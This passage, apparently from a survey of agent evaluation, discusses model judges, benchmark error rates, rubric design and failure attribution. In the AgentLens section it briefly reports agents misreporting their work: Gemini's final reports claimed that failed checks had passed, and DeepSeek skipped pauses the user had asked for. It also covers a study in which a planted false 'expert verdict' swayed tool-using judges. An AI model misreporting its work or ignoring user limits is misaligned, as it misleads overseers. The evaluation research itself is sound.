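More screenshots help a judge only when the evidence appeared earlier in the run. In one task, the agent created a folder and then navigated elsewhere, and judges marked the run as a failure because the final screen showed a different location. Earlier screenshots can't fix the error in another task, where the agent typed a note under the right filename but never saved the file, and judges passed the run. A verifier that can also read files and databases has an advantage in such cases. On OSWorld, *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that such a verifier passed 14% of failed runs, compared with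 28% for a judge that only assessed the recorded run.

On the AndroidWorld runs, the benchmark's own checks, which use code to read the phone's stored data, agreed with people 94.6% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the simple judge on GPT-5-mini. Rules can therefore be more reliable than they were on the web benchmarks.

The choice of judge model affects the type of error as well as the number. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successes that the judges had marked as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, and 71 were failures that the judges had marked as successes. When the task was to find the nearest parking lot, for example, judges accepted any parking lot.

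Rosset and colleagues compared three judges on 106 web runs that outside annotators had labelled. The WebVoyager judge receives up to 30 screenshots and the final reply, but not the actions. WebJudge receives all the actions and a few relevant screenshots, but not the reply. The team's own Universal Verifier receives both the actions and the reply, and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion of a rubric.

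| Judge and model | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

A newer model removed much of the older judges' leniency, and the verifier's design removed more. But the verifier also failed nearly a third of the successful runs, so it suits a team that wants few false passes better than one that wants an accurate success rate. On another 140 runs, it passed only 1% of the failures, but its developers had used those runs to develop it, so the 8% figure is a better guide to its performance on new runs.

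### When judge errors change the ranking

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the 30 judges would rank agents as people do. They treated each of the four agents on each of the six benchmarks as a separate entry, which gave 24 success rates to rank. Judge errors moved some entries by up to 13 places. The rank correlation with the human order ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 across judges, where 1 means an identical order.

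The most accurate judge had a correlation of 0.97, although its success rates were off by 6.4 points on average. The 24 true rates range from 14% to 89%, and an error of 6 points rarely changes the order of rates spread that widely. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that the judge can tell apart two agents with similar scores.

A short calculation shows when the order is safe. Let H be an agent's true success rate, s the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and f the share of failed runs that it passes. The score the judge reports is

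J = s × H + f × (1 − H) = f + (s − f) × H

If s and f are the same for every agent, a higher H always gives a higher J, so J ranks the agents correctly even if every score is off. The gaps between agents do shrink. For the most accurate judge, s was 96% and f about 15%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 8.

A lenient judge can make the gap between two agents look much smaller. WebVoyager's judge gave GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6% and the small model Fara-7B 74.6%, a gap of 16 points. The Universal Verifier gave them 71.0% and 37.9% on nearly the same runs, a gap of 33 points.

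In practice, f differs between agents. If the verifier's labels are correct, WebVoyager's judge passed 72% of GPT-5's failures and 60% of Fara-7B's. On the phone tasks, the simple judge running on GPT-5-mini passed 37.5% of the failures of the agent that used the same model, and 10.7% of the other agents' failures. Some of this gap may come from the judge's bias towards its own model, but the other four judge models also passed more of that agent's failures than of the other agents', by about 16 points on average. That agent was the strongest of the four, and a strong agent's failures probably look more like successes.

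Lù and colleagues used precision, the share of a judge's passes that are right, as their main measure, but it was a poor basis for choosing a judge to rank agents. Across the 30 judges, precision had no correlation (0.00) with how well they ranked agents. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge passes and the share of failures it fails, had a correlation of 0.87. The judge that ranked agents worst was right in 91% of its passes but recognised only 67% of the successes.

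### OSWorld-Pro: credit for each subgoal

Under pass-or-fail grading, an agent that forgets to save at the end scores zero, the same as one that fails at the first step. *OSWorld-Pro* (September 2026) divides 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. A language model split each task into subgoals that each have one objective, need one application, and are either complete or not. People then corrected the lists and kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on the earlier ones.

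The annotators' guide gives the example of a presentation. The agent must open the file, add a slide at the end, change the slide's title to "Closing remarks", and save the result under a new name. For every step of a run, an annotator records four things:

- which subgoal the step is aimed at
- whether the subgoal is feasible in this environment
- whether the step makes progress on it
- whether the step completes it

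A click that creates the new slide is aimed at the second subgoal, makes progress on it and completes it. An agent that does everything except save has completed three of the four subgoals.

A second person labelled the runs independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.987 for which subgoal each step targeted, 0.847 for feasibility, 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion. Labelling one task took 5 to 20 hours.

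The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, receives the entire run, including all the screenshots, in one request. The table compares it with the second person. The step score is the average F1 over the four labels, weighting yes and no answers equally. The task figure is the average error in the share of subgoals completed.

| Level | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Step: agreement on the four labels | 82.0 | 95.4 |
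| Subgoal: correct on whether the agent completed it | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Task: average error in share completed | 7.0 points | 4.0 points |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals, but much weaker at the step level on feasibility (61.9 against 91.6) and progress (74.7 against 94.1). This matters for debugging. *OSWorld-Pro* reports, for example, that only 39% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. A difference that large is informative, but one of a few points could come from the judge.

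Judging all 305 runs cost about $250, or 82 cents each. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna judged them all for about $15 and was right on 91.2% of subgoals.

Partial credit can produce a different ranking from whole-task success.

| Agent | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% |
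| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 finished the most tasks, but GPT-5.6 Luna completed more of the subgoals, which suggests that Luna got further in the tasks it failed. The first column is more useful to someone who needs a finished presentation, and the second to a developer measuring progress on tasks that agents rarely finish. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes another benchmark of long computer tasks, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its leaderboard gives both the share of tasks with every checkpoint passed and the average share of checkpoints passed.

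The judge's scores can distinguish Kimi K3 from the other agents in the table, but they can't reliably rank the top six. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 are 2 points apart, or about six tasks out of 305. The judge was wrong on 5.9% of subgoals in its test, and one wrongly failed subgoal is enough to fail a completed task. Even a perfect judge could not establish the order from one run per task, because a 2-point gap has a standard error of roughly 3 points from chance alone.

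GPT-5.6 Sol also judged its own runs. It scored itself below four other models, which *OSWorld-Pro* presents as somewhat reassuring. The model may still have favoured itself, since human judges might have scored it even lower.

### Checking a ranking with a labelled sample

The usual way to check a judge is to have people label some runs and count how often it agrees with them. For *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for generating training data, annotators assessed 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 87 (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). This agreement rate helps in deciding whether to trust the judge to filter runs. Ranking agents also depends on whether the judge makes the same errors for each one, so people have to label runs from every agent being compared.

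Suppose a company tests two shopping agents on the same 300 tasks. The judge passes 78% of agent A's runs and 75% of agent B's. People then label a random sample of 100 runs from each agent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on all 300 runs | 78% | 75% |
| Sampled runs that the judge wrongly passed | 9 | 5 |
| Sampled runs that the judge wrongly failed | 4 | 6 |
| Agreement with people | 87% | 89% |
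| Judge's net error | +5 points | −1 point |
| Corrected score | 73% | 76% |

The judge is about equally accurate for both agents, but its errors favour A. The net error is the share of runs wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed, and subtracting it from the judge's score gives the corrected score. After the correction, B leads by 3 points.

The corrected lead is uncertain because it depends on a sample. Let w be the share of sampled runs that the judge got wrong, d the net error, n the number of labelled runs and N the total number of runs. The standard error of the net error is

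√((w − d²) / n × (1 − n/N))

This gives a standard error of 2.9 points for A and 2.7 for B. The standard error of the difference between them is √(2.9² + 2.7²), or about 4 points. The 95% interval for the true result on these 300 tasks runs from A leading by 5 points to B leading by 11, so the company can't rank the agents on this evidence.

To reduce the margin from 8 points to 3, people would have to label about 234 of each agent's 300 runs. They might as well label all 300, which would remove the judge's error but not the uncertainty about how the agents would perform on other tasks.

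If the judge had put A 20 points ahead instead of 3, A would still have led by 14 points, give or take 8, after correction with the same labels. Labeling 100 runs per agent is therefore enough to confirm a large gap, provided that people label the runs without seeing the judge's verdict. In Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome labels after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly all from success to failure. Some had probably missed a real fault, but others may have deferred to the verifier they were supposed to check.

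## DevAI: checking many requirements with a judge that inspects the work

DevAI divides a software project into requirements and gives credit for each, as OSWorld-Pro does with the subgoals of a computer task. It also records which requirements depend on others. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents DevAI together with a judge that opens the agent's files and looks for evidence on each requirement.

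In each of DevAI's 55 tasks, an agent has to build a small AI program, such as one that recognises emotions in speech. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, or six to seven each on average. A separate list of optional preferences covers criteria that are harder to verify, such as whether an image is "visually appealing".

### How one unmet requirement affects the others

One task asks for a program that forecasts sales for the Rossmann chain of shops. It has seven requirements.

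| | Requirement | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Load the Rossmann sales data | nothing |
| R1 | Split the data into training and test sets | R0 |
| R2 | Train a forecasting model of a specified type and save it | R1 |
| R3 | Save a plot of the forecast under a given filename | R1, R2 |
| R4 | Save a plot comparing predicted with actual sales | R1 to R3 |
| R5 | Save a web page with the forecast and comparison plots | R1 to R4 |
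| R6 | Let the reader explore different forecast periods on that page | R5 |

DevAI gives two scores. One counts every requirement the agent met, and the other counts a met requirement only if the agent also met that requirement's prerequisites.

Suppose the agent fails to download the data, invents sales figures, and does everything else correctly. It meets six of seven requirements on the simple count and none when dependencies apply. The zero is reasonable because a forecast based on invented sales is useless. If the agent fails only R6, it scores six out of seven either way.

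Dependencies can also make a trivial mistake lower the score sharply. An agent that saves the forecast plot under the wrong filename fails R3 and therefore R4, R5 and R6, so it scores three out of seven, although the web page may work perfectly. In the speech task, a chart of which emotions the program confuses counts only if the agent also saved the program's accuracy to a text file, but the chart can be correct without that file. One requirement should depend on another only if its result is worthless without the other, not just because it usually comes later.

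Zhuge and colleagues tested three open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, with 30 minutes per task. According to human experts, GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements when each was counted separately, and 29.0% when a requirement counted only if the ones it depended on were also met. OpenHands met 42.9% and 28.7%, and MetaGPT met 22.1% and 6.6%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one of the 55 tasks in full, and MetaGPT completed none.

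### People, a plain judge and an agent judge

Three AI experts from the research team first graded every requirement separately. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts. They had discussed only basic standards beforehand, and each settled unclear cases differently. One passed code if it ran and did what was required, while another read the code without running it.

The experts then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which served as the reference for all the graders. On GPT-Pilot's work, one expert had differed from the consensus on 23.8% of requirements, while a majority vote of the three had differed on 6.0%.

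For each requirement, the agent judge maps the project's files, picks out up to five that the requirement refers to, and reads them, including images and documents. If the trajectory is available, it also extracts the steps and error messages that concern those files. A language model then labels the requirement "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and cites its evidence. The plain judge gives its verdicts without selecting evidence this way.

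| Agreement with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, no trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Plain judge, with trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agent judge, no trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agent judge, with trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Single expert, average of three | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

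The agent judge did about as well as a single expert but worse than the three experts' majority vote. The plain judge agreed with the experts 84.2% of the time on MetaGPT, but MetaGPT failed 78% of its requirements, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed 78% of the time.

Two features of the study bias the comparison in opposite directions. Each expert took part in the debate that produced the consensus, which raises the experts' agreement with it. But the team chose the judge's components by testing them on OpenHands' results for the same tasks, so the judge's 90% on OpenHands is a score on its development set.

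In those tests, the judge agreed with the consensus on 65% of OpenHands' requirements when it had only the final question. Adding a map of the files raised this to 76%, reading the files to 82%, and locating the relevant ones to 90%. Agreement fell when the judge was also given a memory of its earlier verdicts. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that passing one requirement made the judge too likely to pass the next, but the evidence is weak because the drop was no more than eight verdicts.

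The judge's 90% accuracy on individual requirements isn't enough to grade whole tasks reliably. If its errors are independent, it gets all seven verdicts on the sales task right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The judge marked three of GPT-Pilot's tasks as complete, while the experts marked only one.

The experts spent 86.5 hours grading, which would cost about $1,300 even at $15 an hour. The agent judge took two hours and cost $30.58. The plain judge took 11 minutes but cost nearly as much, $29.63, because it did not select what to read.

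These results date from October 2024. They support the judge's design but don't show how accurate a current model would be in the same role.

### AJ-Bench: when access to the environment helps

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations in which a judge needs more than the trajectory. The trajectory may not record the state of the environment, or the verdict may depend on a fact the judge doesn't know. The survey compares five agent judges on three benchmarks and finds uneven gains, but those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers, not the ability to find missing evidence.

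*AJ-Bench*, from April 2026, tests that ability directly. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories from web searches, work with files and databases, and office applications. For the searches, the judge can open web pages. For the other tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions to rebuild the final environment, which the judge can then inspect.

The table gives F1 scores, calculated here from the runs that a judge passes instead of those it flags.

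| Type of work | Trajectories | GPT-5-mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek V3.2, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 156 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 100 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| Presentations | 42 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
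| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Average | | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Tools raised both models' averages by about 13 points. The choice of model also mattered, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools.

The gains were largest for presentations and smallest for databases. Much of the difference is probably because the trajectory of a database task already contains the commands and their results, while a list of clicks shows little of the finished slides.

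F1 makes the database scores look better than they are. About 47 of the 100 database runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 64. Even with tools, DeepSeek passed 57% of the failed database runs and 49% of the failed file runs.

The judge usually made its mistakes when interpreting evidence it had already collected. On the file tasks, DeepSeek as judge misread a tool's output in about 56% of its errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 37%. Its errors rarely came from calling the wrong tool or none at all. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs and noted that the instruction could mean moving every copy, but passed the run because the agent's reading was "defensible".

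More reasoning or access to tools doesn't reliably prevent such errors. GPT-5-mini's average rose to 76.0 at medium reasoning effort but fell to 73.8 at high effort. Access to tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks from 69.8 to 62.7.

### A judge that defers to an earlier verdict

A claimed expert opinion can also override what a judge has found. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, added one false sentence to the prompts of four tool-using judges, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the dataset. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved, then deferred to the expert and failed the run.

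A warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced these harmful changes from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the false sentence always contradicted the judge, so it also led the judge to correct some wrong verdicts. The warning reduced those corrections from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues knew what the false sentence would be when they wrote the warning, so the warning may work less well against other hints.

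An evaluator can avoid the problem by leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt, including the judge's own verdicts on other requirements. The result also makes Zhuge and colleagues' suspicion about memory more plausible.

### AgentLens: formal checks and written reviews

*AgentLens*, which the coding-assistant company Explyt released in July 2026, combines code checks with model reviews of entire trajectories. It has 16 Java programming scenarios based on developer interviews and summaries of real use. Each agent attempts every scenario twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with an irritable one.

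The formal checks run tests, look for code errors, and confirm that the agent changed the right files and no others. A run passes only if it passes every check for its scenario. A judge running on GPT-5.4 then scores the run on five qualities: the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidance of common pitfalls, pleasantness for the user, and use of tools. It also writes a review of each quality, citing the steps it relied on. The overall quality index is the plain average of these five scores and the formal pass rate.

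| Model (harness) | Formal pass rate | End result | Instructions | Quality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (Explyt) | 81.2 | 94 | 75 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (Explyt) | 75.0 | 78 | 70 | 73.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) | 90.6 | 80 | 62 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Explyt) | 87.5 | 73 | 50 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Explyt) | 71.9 | 62 | 52 | 54.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Explyt) | 42.9 | 29 | 33 | 28.1 |

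Sonnet 4.6 passed the formal checks most often but scored well below Opus 4.7 in the reviews. DeepSeek V4 Flash often produced working code by skipping pauses and limits the user had asked for, which the formal checks mostly don't cover. The formal pass rates are imprecise, since Sonnet's lead over Opus comes from 3 of 32 runs.

The reviews also helped with debugging. Some of Gemini's final reports listed all checks as passed when the trajectory recorded failures. Kimi scored low largely because a fault at the service that supplied the model garbled the arguments of its tool calls. Of 21 reviews of Kimi's tool use, 20 noted the fault and 20 recorded successful calls once the arguments had the right form. In a weekly test of Explyt's own agent, a review traced worse results to a crash when the agent ran several tools at once.

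There is less evidence that the reviews are accurate. Explyt compared its judge with people only in small, informal experiments and has not published an agreement study. It tested for self-preference by having GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of runs, one from each model. The judges chose different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons, each favouring its own model family in 18% and the other's in 5%. Pleasantness accounted for 11 of the 29 comparisons in which each judge favoured its own family, more than any other quality.

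For these comparisons, the judge also receives the earlier review of each run and treats it as the main evidence. This saves work, but a mistake in the earlier review may carry over into the comparison, given what Brown and colleagues found.

### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

A criterion works best when it states one observable fact. DevAI's speech task requires the agent to implement "audio preprocessing, including noise removal and normalization" in a particular file. If the agent normalises the volume but leaves the noise, a strict grader fails the requirement and a lenient one may pass it. With separate criteria for noise removal, normalisation and the file's location, both graders can record the same facts.

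The table shows how an evaluator could rewrite parts of the sales task.

| Original wish | Observable criterion | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Save a comparison plot | An image file exists under the required name | code |
| | The image shows predicted and actual sales as two labelled lines | judge that can see the image |
| Let readers explore forecast periods | Choosing another period changes the forecast on the page | code or a judge that operates a browser |
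| Capture seasonal trends | The forecast has a smaller error on the test data than repeating last year's sales | code |

Each criterion should also get its own verdict. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of a task. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluation* does this for an example support agent, asking five questions in separate calls. One question, whether the reply was "complete and actionable", still combines two criteria, since a reply can give clear steps but leave out the last one.

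A judge without a browser can't tell whether the forecast page responds to the reader. If it must answer yes or no, it will guess, so Anthropic suggests allowing the answer "Unknown". The evaluator should report unknowns separately. With 70 passes, 20 failures and 10 unknowns, the pass rate lies between 70% and 80% if the other verdicts are right. Many unknowns on one criterion suggest that the judge needs another tool or that a person should grade that criterion.

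Code can also check that a judge has cited evidence for its verdicts. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark of web interfaces built by agents, requires the judge to pass or fail each criterion and link to evidence. Code confirms that the evidence exists and is of a permitted type, and sends faulty verdicts back for up to three more rounds. This catches a judge that says a button works without having run the page. It wouldn't catch the error with the duplicate files, where the judge drew the wrong conclusion from sound evidence.

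When code can determine whether a criterion is met, the code's result should take precedence over the judge's. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, some criteria have a code check, and if the check fails, the criterion fails regardless of the judge's decision.

### When an average hides a failed requirement

Suppose the online shop grades kettle refunds on ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is the identity check. An agent that skips the check but meets the other nine criteria scores 90%, so it passes if the pass mark is 80%.

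Averages can also rank agents wrongly. Agent A skips the identity check in one trial out of five and is otherwise perfect. Agent B always checks identity but never tells the customer when the money will arrive. The table shows their average scores under three rules for scoring a trial without an identity check.

| Rule when the identity check is missing | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Lose only that criterion's points | 98% | 90% |
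| Cap the trial's score at 60% | 92% | 90% |
| Set the trial's score to zero | 80% | 90% |

Only the last rule puts B first. A cap would have to be below 50% to do the same.

The problem grows with the number of criteria. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, and when all of them apply, the accuracy of the final calculation counts for 10.4% of the score. A spreadsheet with the wrong final answer could therefore score almost 90% if it met every other criterion. In *AgentLens*, an agent that failed every formal check but scored 90 on all five judged qualities would have an index of 75, higher than GPT-5.5's.

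*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a simple test for this weakness. Failure score retention is the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. If all weights are positive and sᵢ is criterion i's share of the total weight, then

failure score retention = 1 − the smallest sᵢ among the core criteria

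For the ten refund criteria it is 90%, which shows before any agent runs that the average can't enforce the identity check.

Making such criteria mandatory solves this. *KWBench* (2026), which tests professional work, gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails. Otherwise, with g and i as the shares of "good-to-have" and "ideal" criteria met,

score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

This is because some errors, such as a wrong discount rate in a financial model, make the rest of the work worthless. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) does the same for a machining task, where the agent gets no credit for the part's shape if the cutting tool would collide with something.

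Giving a zero for every serious fault hides differences between weak agents. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, four models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so pass-or-fail grading would barely separate them. The benchmark therefore gives a zero only when an agent breaks a basic condition, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. Missing an essential property only caps the score, for example at 60%. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) instead caps the average at the lowest score on any critical check.

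Mandatory criteria also magnify the grader's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails each of five mandatory criteria 3% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gives a score of zero to about 14% of perfect runs (1 − 0.97⁵). This is a strong reason to grade mandatory criteria with code wherever possible. In *Bank-World*, every criterion that requires a particular action is mandatory and has a code check that overrides the judge.

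## Who&When and TRAIL: finding the step where a run went wrong

A developer can't tell from a pass rate what to change. Suppose two refund agents each pass 70% of their tasks. The first fails only when the payment service times out. The second misreads the refund policy in some runs and picks the wrong order in others. The first agent's harness needs to retry the payment, while the second agent needs better instructions or tools. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find the step where each failed run went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution.

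### The decisive error

The decisive error is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. It can come well before the first visible sign of failure.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table with one of the rankings. At step 16, a second agent compared the rankings, and at step 19 the system answered five. The correct answer was six.

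The wrong answer appears at step 19, but that step only reports the result of the comparison. The table from step 12 was correct, with *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, the second agent included *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. Correcting that step gives the right answer, so the decisive error is at step 16. A developer who looked only at the end of the run might have added a check on the counting, which was not the problem.

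In longer runs the gap can be much wider. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the median distance from the root cause to the end of the run ranges from 24 to 186 steps, depending on the source of the runs.

Some failures have no single decisive error. If the refund agent pays $400 instead of $40 and also closes the wrong customer's ticket, correcting only one mistake still leaves a failed run, so neither meets the definition of a decisive error.

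An agent can also fail by doing too little. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs on τ-bench tasks and looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required final state. Only 66 runs (11%) contained such a change. In the rest, the agent typically stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible. For these runs, they label the step where the agent gave up, but this is only a convention.

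### Who&When: naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents share a task. Of these runs, 126 come from systems that a program assembled and average about nine steps, while the other 58 come from hand-built systems and average about 29. Annotators read each run, recorded the responsible agent and the decisive step, and settled uncertain cases together.

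Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using a judge to find the error:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole run and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the run contains the error, then divides that half again until one step remains.

For a run of 29 steps, the step-by-step method can take 29 calls to the judge, while binary search takes about five. But if the judge picks the wrong half during binary search, the search can no longer reach the right step.

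The best method in 2025 named the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of runs. The highest accuracy for finding the step where the run went wrong was only 25.5% on the short runs and 8.8% on the long ones. Reading the whole run worked best for identifying the agent, while going through it one step at a time worked best for finding the step.

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and added their own method, DeFA. The table shows their results with the model GLM-5.2 on all 184 runs.

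| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA first links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. In the film run, it connects the table at step 12 to the comparison at step 16 and the answer at step 19. It then follows these links from each suspicious step back to the sources and forward to the effects. A model then judges which correction would have made the failed run succeed. Deng and colleagues tested seven existing methods with GLM-5.2, and the best found the exact step in 43.5% of runs.

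Reading the whole run came within three steps of the error almost as often as DeFA did. Most of these runs are short, so coming that close may not be good enough, even for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. Two steps picked at random from a nine-step run are within three steps of each other 63% of the time.

Other tests of current models give similar figures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by prompting them directly. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on short runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on long runs (Claude Opus 4.8). These percentages are consistent with samples of about 63 short and 28 long runs, so the long-run figure would have a standard error of about 9 points.

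Some of the judges' answers that were marked wrong may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible explanations, and that much of the models' apparent weakness comes from benchmarks that accept only one. In the film run, one expert might blame the comparison and another the lack of a final check. Both answers could lead to a useful fix, but Who&When accepts only the first.

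### Planted errors and easy patterns

For *Who&When Pro* (2026), researchers replayed the first part of a successful run exactly and then injected an error, instead of labelling natural errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the label doesn't depend on an annotator's judgment. This produced 12,326 failed runs. On 300 of them, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the all-at-once method.

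The scores are probably higher than on Who&When because the task is easier. The runs average only 7.5 steps, according to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The planted errors can also be recognisable from their wording, like some of the planted faults at the support desk. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that read the reasoning for one step at a time picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning. A judge can therefore score well on those runs without following how one step affected another.

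A method can also sometimes find the labeled error from its position alone. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time, mostly because many labels mark the point where the agent gave up. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule does little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best position-only rule, whose accuracy anyone can calculate from the published labels.

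### TRAIL: finding every error in a run

A developer usually wants to fix every serious fault in a run, including those that didn't decide the result. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled all the errors in 148 trajectories for *TRAIL*. The agents were either answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark or working on software issues from SWE-bench. Each trajectory consists of spans, which are units of work such as one call to a model or a tool.

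Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging recorded the location, type and impact of each error. They found 841 errors, between five and six per trajectory. Labelling and checking took nearly two hours per trajectory. Reviewers checked 63 of the trajectories and changed the labels on about 5% of the spans.

TRAIL divides more than 20 error types into reasoning errors, such as inventing a tool's result, system errors, such as exceeding a service's rate limit, and planning errors, such as repeating a call needlessly. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of all errors. This figure doesn't show how common those mistakes are in ordinary use, because the researchers added constraints, such as limits on output length, to the software tasks to provoke errors.

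The strictest measure, joint accuracy, requires a judge to identify both the location and the type of an error. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the GAIA runs and 5.0% on the SWE-bench runs. Three of the eight models could not process the SWE-bench runs because the records were too long.

A year later, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) reported joint accuracies of 61.6% and 63.8% in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. Their method uses GPT-5.4 to judge each span separately and adds checks of the whole run. The same model scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each run in one go. The researchers' company, Deepchecks, makes an evaluation product.

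Deepchecks measured the share of the judge's reported errors that were correct, while Raj and colleagues at Scale AI measured the share of labelled errors that the judge found. If a run has six labelled errors and the judge reports only two, both correctly, the judge scores 100% on the first measure and 33% on the second. The best joint accuracy that Raj and colleagues report, 20.7% for GPT-5.5, is therefore not comparable with the Deepchecks figures.

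Judging spans separately suits TRAIL better than Who&When because many of TRAIL's errors, such as malformed tool calls, are visible in a single span. In Who&When, the task is to find the decisive error, and whether an error was decisive depends on what happened afterwards. Even on TRAIL, judging spans separately misses some faults. In one run, it caught a malformed call and an invented answer, but only the checks of the whole run caught the irrelevant searches and the repeated failing calls.

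Judges also tend to settle on the first plausible explanation when a run is long. To counter this, Raj and colleagues asked the judge to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read, over three further rounds. On TRAIL, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score for error types from 0.48 to 0.54 and the cost per run from $1.59 to $3.43. A majority vote of four separate answers cost $6.52 per run and lowered the score to 0.43.

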